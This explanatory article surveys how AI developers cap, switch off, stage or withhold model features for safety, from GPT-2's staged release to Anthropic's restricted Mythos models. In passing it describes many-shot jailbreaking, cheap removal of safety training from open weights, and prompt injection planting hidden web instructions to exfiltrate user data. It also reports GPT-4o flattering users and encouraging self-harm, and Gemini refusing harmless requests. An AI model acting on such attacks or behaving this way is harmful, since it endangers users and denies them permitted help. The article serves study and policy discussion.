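# When AI developers limit or withhold product features for safety reasons

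## What it means to limit an AI product for safety

AI developers sometimes cite safety as the reason for restricting what a product can do, how much people can use it, or who can have it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did this in two different ways in the spring of 2026. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), only selected companies and maintainers of critical software could use it. On June 9 the company put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Anyone could use it for programming or financial analysis, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that touched on hacking, biology or chemistry.

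In April Anthropic limited who could use its model, and in June it limited which subjects its public model, Fable 5, would help with. The Glasswing partners also got a new model in June, Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers or checking who holds an account.

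### Where a developer can set a limit

A developer's most basic decision is whether to publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can offer a hosted model, keeping the weights and letting people use the model on its own servers, or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

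Before that, the developer can shape the model in training, by teaching it to refuse certain requests or by filtering dangerous material out of the text it learns from. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering has sharply reduced what some models know about topics relevant to biological weapons, but that one attempt on an OpenAI model did not work. Filtering seems to work better on whole fields of science than on habits such as toxic language. It is an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills and leave defensive security skills intact. Hacking skill is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful work, and both kinds of work draw on much of the same knowledge.

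The developer can next set limits at the interface, by deciding how long a text the model can handle, whether it can browse the web or run code, and whether users can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). These limits depend on the developer not releasing the model's weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about its offensive output. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text, and users could find an adequate substitute online.

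A developer can also put a classifier around the model, which is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. The developer can then refuse the flagged request or use a fallback, which means handing it to a less capable model. Classifiers sometimes block or divert harmless requests, which are called false positives, and sometimes miss harmful ones. A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is called a jailbreak. Developers can accept more false positives to miss fewer harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. A classifier can have a large effect without any change to the model's weights. In Anthropic's own tests of hacking skill, the unfiltered model scored far above Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 with its filters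 on scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

Finally, a developer can apply limits to the user's account. Shevlane separates controls in the software from controls in the procedure for getting access. In his example, a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, which would make the model worse for everyone. Or it could ask customers what they intend to do and turn away those who want diagnoses.

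### What a developer can take back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from one popular site at more than 3 million a month and point out that nobody could reverse this release. OpenAI could stop distributing the file, but every existing copy would still work.

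*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the host of a model can still do after release, which includes monitoring how people use it, slowing or cutting off their access, updating the safeguards, investigating abuse, and retiring the model. The host can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can trivially disable a filter outside the model, and refusal training is not much harder to remove. The paper cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

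That changes what a developer has to know before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company simulated an attacker by fine-tuning copies of gpt-oss-120b for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. It then checked whether they reached its "High" capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. The copies stayed below that threshold. OpenAI also looked at marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. On most of its biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. That comparison is a reasonable argument for one release but a weaker one for a long series. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one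 even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

The irreversibility runs only one way. A developer that withholds open weights today can publish them next month, so waiting keeps both options open.

Hosting a model doesn't give its developer complete control over it. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. Withdrawing a model also becomes more harmful as more customers rely on it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that a sudden shutdown can break products that other companies have built on the model, and in some industries could lead to deaths.

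### The kinds of limit

Seven kinds of limit come up again and again.

- A cap restricts how much or how often people can use a product. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts, discovers that automated agents are using the extra room for a political destabilisation campaign, and brings the old limit back.
- A switched-off function is one ability that the developer removes or never offers. Google's image-analysis service could recognise faces, but only those of a particular set of celebrities, and Google restricted who could use even that.
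- A staged release widens access or capability step by step, with a review between steps. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, from the smallest up.
- A delay moves a release back while the developer does more safety work. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, and BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes the explanation of its chief executive, Sam Altman: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."
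- A cancellation ends a release for good, before or after launch. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016, within 16 hours, because of its toxic output.
- Vetted access gives a capability only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Mythos Preview is the example here, and its aim was a head start, a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers lack.
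- A filter with fallback lets everyone use the product but passes requests on certain subjects to a weaker model, as Fable 5 did with biology.

Developers combine these freely. O'Brien and colleagues treat them as a toolbox and suggest, for instance, that a company might let only outside auditors fine-tune a model.

One of Fable 5's limits doesn't fit the list well. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of a measure against people who use the model for some kinds of AI development, such as designing the chips that train models. Anthropic makes Fable 5 itself less effective in these cases, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings as it runs, rather than handing the request to a weaker model. This is closest to switching off a function, but the user isn't told. Users may therefore trust a worse answer when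 they would have had the chance to take the work elsewhere if their request had gone openly to Opus 4.8.

### Telling a safety limit from other limits

Companies hold products back for many reasons besides safety, and calling a product dangerous can help advertise it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, though he expected that the caution about Claude Mythos was warranted.

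A limit is a safety limit if the developer would lift it were the stated danger to disappear while cost, law and competition stayed the same. If the developer would still keep the limit, it has another reason for doing so, whatever reason it gave publicly.

Nobody can run this experiment, but a good clue is whether the developer said in advance what would have to change before it lifted the limit. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* made general release of Mythos depend on safeguards that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built. Fable 5 then arrived with new classifiers, as one would expect if the limit was for safety. The evidence is inconclusive because the price also fell, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $10 for Fable 5 (a token is a word or a piece of one). If Fable 5 was also cheaper to run, general release would have become easier for reasons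 unrelated to danger.

A usage cap imposed because computing power is short fails the test for a safety limit, since the shortage would remain even if the model posed no danger. At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay by use until the company had enough capacity. Later events also suggest that this cap was not about safety. From July 20, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans, at half of their usage limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change to competition, chiefly from GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters on the same model, unlike the cap, do address safety, so the test has to be applied to each limit rather than to the product as a whole.

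A feature missing in one country for legal reasons also doesn't count as the developer's own safety limit. If a company leaves out face recognition where the law forbids it, the feature will stay out until the law changes, even if the company believes it is harmless. Lawmakers may have had safety in mind, but then the safety judgement is theirs. In an extreme case, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger outright, but the company kept the models off and restored Fable 5 on July 1, the day after the government lifted the order.

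A new classifier remained in place after the order ended. Anthropic trained it to block the jailbreak that had alarmed the government, but it also causes more false positives in ordinary programming. Yet by the company's account, the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work that many weaker models could do. A developer that blocks something it considers close to harmless may be widening its safety margin or reassuring a regulator, and the classifier would look the same either way.

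The hardest example is hidden reasoning text. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer may choose not to show them. The developer can have a sound safety reason, since the steps may contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out. It also has a commercial reason, since a competitor could use the text to train its own model. The developer would probably keep hiding the text to protect its secrets even if the danger were gone, so the limit fails the test. But the safety reason could still be genuine, and enough by itself to justify the limit.

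For such cases, it helps to repeat the thought experiment, this time removing the commercial motive and keeping the danger. If the developer would keep the limit both times, safety and commercial interest are each sufficient reasons for it, and "mixed" is the accurate label. Fable 5's filter against distillation (training a new model on the answers of an existing one) probably belongs here. Anthropic argues that copies of its model's abilities could spread without safeguards, and it also has an obvious commercial interest in not being copied.

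### Three sources of harm

A limit can pass the test and still be the wrong one, because "safety" covers several problems. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as the loss of jobs. Limits on a single product can do little about systemic risks. For the other risks, it is useful to ask whether the harm starts with a user who intends it, a product that hurts its own user, or a model that does something nobody authorised.

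A limit meant to prevent misuse has to hold against people who deliberately try to get around it. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network will lie about the purpose, rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces and try again. Developers therefore restrict access to vetted users and use classifiers with wide safety margins.

When a product harms its own user, there is usually no malicious person to keep out. GPT-4o flattered ordinary customers, who would all have passed an identity check. The remedy was to change the product's behaviour by returning to the older version. For other products, it might be to switch off a function or limit the length of conversations.

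AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, can also take unauthorised actions while working for an honest user on a harmless request. A filter that checks only requests would miss this. The relevant limits are on which tools the model may use, whether it has internet access, and when it must stop for approval. Toh and Jain grade systems from 0, for those that only respond to prompts, to 4, for those that can acquire resources, create further agents or modify their own deployment. They would restrict access to models at levels 3 and 4 even when the models' other abilities did not call for it. Restricting access would not be enough on its own. Checking the Glasswing partners made criminals less likely to get hold of Mythos Preview, but it could not stop the model from overstepping its instructions on a trusted partner's network.

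## Usage caps and switched-off functions

A usage cap limits how much people can use a function, such as how many messages they can send in a conversation. A switched-off function is one the model could perform but the product doesn't offer. Both limits apply to everyone, or to everyone in a broad group such as minors, so the developer doesn't have to judge a user's intentions.

Usage caps suit harms that build up with use. For example, a chatbot may answer sensibly for ten minutes but strangely after two hours. Other harms can come from a single answer, as when an app tells a man the name of a woman he has photographed on a train. A cap can't prevent these, so the developer has to switch the function off or control who can use it.

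### Bing Chat's turn limit

Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, at first with no limit on conversation length. Some long conversations went badly. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, wrote that his had disturbed him so much that he lost sleep, GeekWire reported.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts to testers, had addressed the problem the night before Roose's column appeared. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the company wrote, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suspected that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Longer conversations make both problems worse because a chatbot uses the whole conversation so far to write each reply, so an odd early exchange keeps influencing later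 ones.

Two days after that post, Microsoft limited testers to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the old conversation from the model's context.

Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns, a third of the length at which it had noticed trouble. It defended the cap with usage data: the vast majority of testers found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the cap also cut off conversations of, for example, 12 turns, which by Microsoft's own account were too short to cause trouble. Microsoft didn't say how many conversations fell in this middle range.

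The cap most hurt testers who had been using the chatbot for entertainment or to explore a subject, a few of them for two hours at a time. Within five days Microsoft acknowledged that many testers wanted longer chats back. It now attributed the cap to a "handful of cases" and raised it to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day.

Microsoft raised the limits again on March 8, to 10 turns per conversation and 120 per day. Digital Trends quoted a Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, who credited the engineers' steady progress. At one point a software regression accidentally cut the conversation limit from eight turns back to six. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reported that Microsoft had added tags to help the model keep track of who had said what. The company then tried limits of 20 and 200 over a weekend, up from 15 and 150, and could have reversed the increase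 if the trouble had returned. Later it raised the limits to 30 and 300 and let people resume old conversations that had reached the earlier limit.

The daily cap is harder to explain as a safety measure. Bing cleared the model's context after every conversation, so a tester's tenth conversation of the day was no more likely to confuse the model than the first. Microsoft kept the daily cap at about ten times the conversation cap nearly every time it raised the limits, but gave no separate reason for the daily cap when it announced them. The daily cap would have discouraged people from spending all day provoking the chatbot, and it would also have saved computing power.

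Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot. It lifted the daily limit of 300 for free users in January 2024, just as it launched a paid plan, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). In April 2024 Microsoft removed the daily and conversation limits for business customers. By early 2025 it was inviting all Copilot users to have extended spoken conversations, in *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice*.

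### GPT-3's rules on length and use

In 2020, three years before Bing Chat, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers as a hosted model. It feared that people would use the model to produce spam and disinformation in bulk, so it limited how much text an application could generate for a user and required developers to get its approval before they released an application to the public. It was reluctant to approve free-form chatbots or tools that posted to social media automatically.

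The length limits were caps, but the rules on use came closer to switching functions off, since they restricted conversation, which GPT-3 was able to hold. These restrictions were hardest on small developers whose ideas depended on long or unpredictable text, such as interactive fiction.

OpenAI dropped its waiting list in November 2021. A year later it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. That month it also released ChatGPT, a free-form chatbot open to anyone with an account.

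### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25, less than a month later. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company would cap their chat time, starting at two hours a day and lowering the limit as the date approached.

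Ending the chats carried its own risk. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the state to warn the public that children might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots. The article also describes a boy who became despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment. After his death, she came to see his despondency as a mix of withdrawal and grief. One case can't show how common such a reaction is. But if the danger lies in children's attachment to a character, a sudden cutoff will be hardest on the most attached children, whom the limit is mainly meant to protect.

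The two-hour cap makes more sense as a way to taper use before the cut-off. Character.AI said it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, and it gave young users lists of other forums and of mental health resources.

Character.AI's ban covers every minor, including those who used the characters only to make up stories with friends. The company promised minors other things to do, such as creating videos, stories and streams with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the ban in its guide to the service.

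Unlike a cap on turns, a limit for one age group requires knowing users' ages. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes a system that combines the company's own age-estimating model with outside tools such as the identity-checking service Persona. If the system misjudges someone's age, an adult could lose the product's main function or a 15-year-old could keep it. The ban also doesn't stop unhappy adults from talking to characters all night. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban, while others questioned the age checks and whether the ban would address the broader harms of chatbots.

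OpenAI chose a milder limit for ChatGPT, which teenagers can still use. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the company estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, adds safeguards that reduce exposure to sensitive or harmful content. The difference is partly due to the product, since teenagers use ChatGPT for homework and much else and would lose more if open-ended chat ended there than on a service built around companionship. But OpenAI's approach does less to prevent overuse, because filtering content does little to reduce the hours someone spends talking.

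### Why Anthropic kept long prompts

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. Researchers have found that very long prompts can weaken a model's refusals. A developer could cap the length, as Microsoft did.

In 2024, Anthropic considered shortening its model's context window to block an attack that relies on long prompts, but decided against it. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which describes the attack, says a shorter window would be the simplest way to prevent it entirely, but the company wanted users to keep the benefits of long inputs. It first tried training the model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack, but attackers could still get harmful answers by using a longer prompt. Checking and modifying the prompt before the model received it worked better, cutting the attack's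 success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

A cap would have brought that rate to zero. Anthropic instead accepted a small remaining risk, and the chance that variants of the attack would evade detection, to avoid a large and certain loss to users. Microsoft's choice was easier because most people finished with Bing within five turns anyway. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in long inputs.

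Context windows have since grown. In March 2026 Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced that the two models would accept a million tokens at the ordinary price per token. Previously customers had to opt in to a test version to use more than 200,000. In the announcement, a company that makes software for lawyers says the model can cross-reference a 400-page deposition against the rest of a case file. Programmers say that when a long session overflowed, the software summarised the earlier part and lost details they needed. Anthropic chose these testimonials to sell the product, but they give a fair idea of the work that a cap would have ruled out.

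### Face identification in GPT-4 with vision

GPT-4 with vision (GPT-4V) is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts photographs. Biometric Update reported that it could name some public figures from their faces, such as people with a Wikipedia page, though it did not search the internet for matching photographs as the face-search companies Clearview AI and PimEyes do.

OpenAI switched off the model's ability to identify people in photographs before it released image input widely in September 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) explains that the company trained the model to refuse when a user asked who someone in a picture was, or whether two pictures showed the same person. The model would also decline to state a person's age or race, or to infer things the picture could not support, such as a woman's job. To test whether the model refused to identify people, OpenAI used photographs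 of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, who stood in for private individuals. The model refused more than 98% of the time.

OpenAI's main worry was privacy, since one correct answer could tell a stranger who somebody was. It was also concerned about bias, because earlier face-recognition systems had worked less well for some races than for others. Some jurisdictions require consent before a company processes biometric data, and OpenAI told the *New York Times* that this was one reason it was not ready to offer face recognition. But the refusal also applied to users in places without such a law, so legal caution was probably not the only motive.

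The limit was broad enough to cover cases where identification would do little harm to privacy, such as an app recognising a film star on a poster or someone who has died. OpenAI listed as open questions whether figures such as the mathematician Alan Turing should be identified and whether blind people should get special consideration.

Blind people had the most to lose. Be My Eyes, an app that connects them with sighted volunteers over video, had been testing Be My AI, a tool that used GPT-4V to describe photographs. Nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people took part in the pilot from March 2023. By September there were 16,000 testers, who asked for 25,000 descriptions a day. They used the tool to read menus and find things they had dropped.

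Blind users also wanted to know what people looked like, but the safeguards interfered. In a July 2023 speech to the National Federation of the Blind, which the federation later printed as *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (Buckley, 2024), the chief executive of Be My Eyes photographed the federation's president on stage, and the system blurred the president's face. Buckley then asked how blind people were supposed to use social media or look at holiday cards with pictures of their grandchildren.

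The app became more restrictive in September. David Redmond, writing for the Irish sight-loss organisation Vision Ireland, says he and two colleagues found that it had stopped blurring faces and begun to reject any image that contained one. The app had given some parents their first ever description of their children, but it no longer worked on family photographs. Redmond describes the arguments in Facebook groups as at boiling point.

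*Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, a statement Be My Eyes published on September 18, 2023, distinguished between identifying a person by name and describing them, for example as bearded and smiling. The block had treated the two alike. Be My Eyes accepted that identification raised legal questions that would take time to settle, and asked only for description. Without it, the company wrote, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs.

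The next day the app was describing faces again. Redmond asked the chief executive what had happened and learned only that the feature was working for the moment. Be My Eyes had published a change to its privacy policy that morning, so the fix may have been as much legal as technical. A week later OpenAI wrote that it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone.

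The privacy concern had some basis, since Redmond reports that the app once told him a person's name when he had not asked for it. He compares the dispute to the rule that taxi drivers must accept guide dogs. Society decided long ago whose interest comes first in the taxi case, but it has not decided whether a blind person's wish to know who is in the room outweighs other people's wish to stay anonymous.

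Under a narrower limit, an app could store photographs of friends who had agreed to it and name only those friends. But the model would then have to judge whether two pictures show the same person, which OpenAI's refusals also covered.

OpenAI had presented its policy as open to revision. In July 2023 the Deccan Herald quoted Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, who wanted "a two-way conversation with the public" about image analysis. The ban on identification outlasted the model. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that it had also trained its newer models, o3 and o4-mini, to refuse to identify people. They refused every ordinary request. When testers tried to trick them, o3 still refused 95% of the time and o4-mini 88%, against 77% for the earlier model o1. The models could therefore still identify people, and a determined user could sometimes get them to do so.

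### Gemini's images of people and election questions

Google went further than OpenAI in February 2024, when it stopped its chatbot Gemini from generating any images of people. Google had tuned Gemini to show people of varied backgrounds but had not accounted for prompts where that made no sense. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini had also become overcautious and refused some harmless prompts.

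The fault mostly affected certain historical and group images, but the pause blocked all images of people, including an imaginary nurse for a leaflet. Google had also been publicly embarrassed, which gave it a reason to act quickly and broadly regardless of the danger to users. It began restoring the function six months later, in August 2024, with a new image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who wrote in English. Google continued to exclude photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and very violent or sexual scenes.

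In early 2024, with votes due in India, the United States and many other countries, Google had Gemini decline questions about elections and refer users to Google Search, because it feared the chatbot would give voters false information. Gemini also declined to give simple facts that it would probably have got right. Users who wanted a fact rather than an explanation lost little, since Google Search was an adequate substitute. A year later, after most of those elections had taken place, Gemini was still declining many political questions.

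### ChatGPT agent without memory

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI launched it without ChatGPT's existing memory feature, which kept details from earlier conversations.

The harm it feared is known as prompt injection. Someone plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them as though they came from the user. For example, a restaurant's page could contain hidden text telling the agent to send the user's personal details to an outside address. An agent with no access to past conversations has fewer details to reveal.

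Leaving memory out of the ChatGPT agent was among the narrowest of these restrictions. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations kept their memory, and users of the agent lost some convenience because they had to repeat details such as being vegetarian. The protection was also limited, since the agent could still read an email account that the user had connected for the task. Leaving out memory reduced what an attacker could steal but did not make an attack less likely to work.

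### How the two kinds of limit compare

Usage caps are crude but easy to enforce. Bing's five-turn limit ended thousands of harmless conversations and could not prevent a bad reply on the third turn. But the limit only required a program to count turns, so nothing a user wrote could change the result. People can sometimes get around a cap by opening a second account.

A developer can switch off a function more reliably by leaving it disconnected than by training the model to refuse. OpenAI didn't connect memory to its agent, so no prompt could turn it on. The ability to identify faces was part of the model itself, so OpenAI had to train the model not to use it. Such refusals work most of the time, as the figures for o3 and o4-mini show, and developers sometimes add classifiers to catch cases where the model fails to refuse.

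Caps are also easier to relax. Microsoft could raise a limit, watch the results for a weekend and lower it again, and it learned something about longer conversations from each change. A developer that switches a function off gets no such evidence about how people would use it. It can get round this by dividing the function into smaller parts, as Google did when it restored images of people but not of identifiable people. Be My Eyes was asking for a similar division when it distinguished description from identification. Much of the harm to legitimate users in these cases came from defining the function too broadly at the start.

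A usage cap mostly affects heavy users, while switching a function off affects everyone who depends on it, a group that can be too small to show up in usage data. Microsoft defended its cap by pointing out that only about 1% of conversations were very long. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have ignored the 16,000 people testing Be My AI, who were a tiny fraction of its users but had more at stake than almost any of the others.

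Whether a limit is ever lifted depends largely on the harm it is meant to prevent. Bing's behaviour in long conversations and Gemini's historical pictures were malfunctions, so better engineering gave the developers a reason to relax the limits. With face identification, the harm comes from correct answers. A model that recognises more faces more reliably gives OpenAI a stronger reason to keep the function off, but it also makes the function more valuable to blind users.

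## Releasing in stages

A developer that can't predict how people will use a product can release a small part of it, watch what happens, and then decide about the rest. This is most useful before a step that is hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights or opening a service that millions of people will come to rely on. If the developer could easily undo all the effects of a release, it could release the whole product at once and correct mistakes as they appeared.

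A developer that wants to learn from a staged release needs a limited first stage, something to measure during it, and a rule for stopping or going on. Suppose a company gives a new tool to 1,000 people and promises to halt the release if more than two of them lose data. Outsiders can check later whether it kept the promise. If the company says only that it will expand the release as its confidence grows, it can expand after almost any result without breaking its word.

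A plain delay has no limited first release, so a company that spends three more months on testing may find many faults but learns nothing about how strangers will behave with the product. A waiting list does create a limited first group, but a company that keeps one because it lacks computing power will admit more people once it has more servers, whatever the first users did. A company can also limit access for both safety and capacity reasons. During the 2022 preview of its image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI kept most people out for safety, but it also limited admitted users to 50 images a day because of the strain on its servers, Michigan Public (2022) reported.

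The first users take a risk on everyone else's behalf. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, objects that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). This objection is stronger when the first stage includes a million people than when it includes a few hundred volunteers who know what they are testing.

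### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could continue it for a page or more in fairly convincing prose, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (February 14, 2019) that it would withhold the full model, training data and training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online.

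OpenAI published only the smallest version in February, with 124 million parameters. It followed with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on November 5. (Its early posts give the first two sizes as 117 and 345 million, which OpenAI later put down to a counting error.)

OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, three months after it decided to withhold the model, according to MIT Technology Review. In February it had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and it said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

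In May, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version, judging that many other groups could already train something similar. It gave the two larger versions to selected partners in AI and security for research, because tests on a small model are a poor guide to what a larger one can do. It also published about 250,000 samples of text from each model and setting, so that anyone could work on detecting machine-written text without having the model.

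By August, four universities were studying the larger models. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers thought GPT-2's news articles were credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

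Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuning makes the model's text harder to detect.

Detection gave the most discouraging results. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector in everyday use would have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to work alone. For example, if a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 online posts, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote. About five in six of the flagged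 posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would catch nearly all 100 and wrongly flag about ten.

OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It argued that publishing the model would help researchers build better detectors. Others had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI wanted to finish the staged release so that later developers would have a complete example to study.

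OpenAI also argued that the last step was small. When Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model, released in November, therefore scored only 0.19 higher than the largest version already public. But OpenAI had published that version less than three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 higher than the largest version available in July, which shows how the small increases that Bengio and colleagues warn about can add up.

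The lack of evidence of misuse was also less reassuring than it sounds, because people ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see what they were writing. OpenAI could look for discussions, code and reported cases, but it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. If the 355-million-parameter version had turned out to be very useful to spammers, OpenAI could have withheld the larger versions but couldn't have recalled that one.

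### The copy from Brown University

Before OpenAI released the full model, two master's students at Brown University trained and published one of the same size. The students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had not worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied.

They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On most test sets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that it wasn't. They also thought that people who wanted to detect machine-written text needed a model to practise on. In April 2023, people were still downloading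 the rebuilt dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023).

After that, OpenAI was withholding something that people could get elsewhere. It had expected this, writing in February that some researchers could reproduce the model and that it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give everyone more time for discussion. By that standard, the strategy gained at least six months.

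The staged release of GPT-2 also led to some restraint. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, and most didn't publish a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his copy on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, and then decided against it. But one group disagreed and published its copy, so a full-size model became available anyway.

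### False alarm or rehearsal

Many researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt because the company had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets while others couldn't get access to it. In November, The Next Web joked about the supposed danger in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), answering the question with "It's out now".

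OpenAI later came close to agreeing with the critics. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It linked this caution to its former belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap, which would leave developers only weaker systems to practise on.

Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. He wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He said OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned each time, and many security experts had thanked it. According to Nolan, his larger worry was that the company was creating a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

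In 2019, the engineer Chip Huyen doubted that the staged release had been much use for a model so easy to copy, but thought it might set a useful precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* revisited this view after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) summarises a 2024 essay by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release. Clark compared the decision to the problem of a trader who can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

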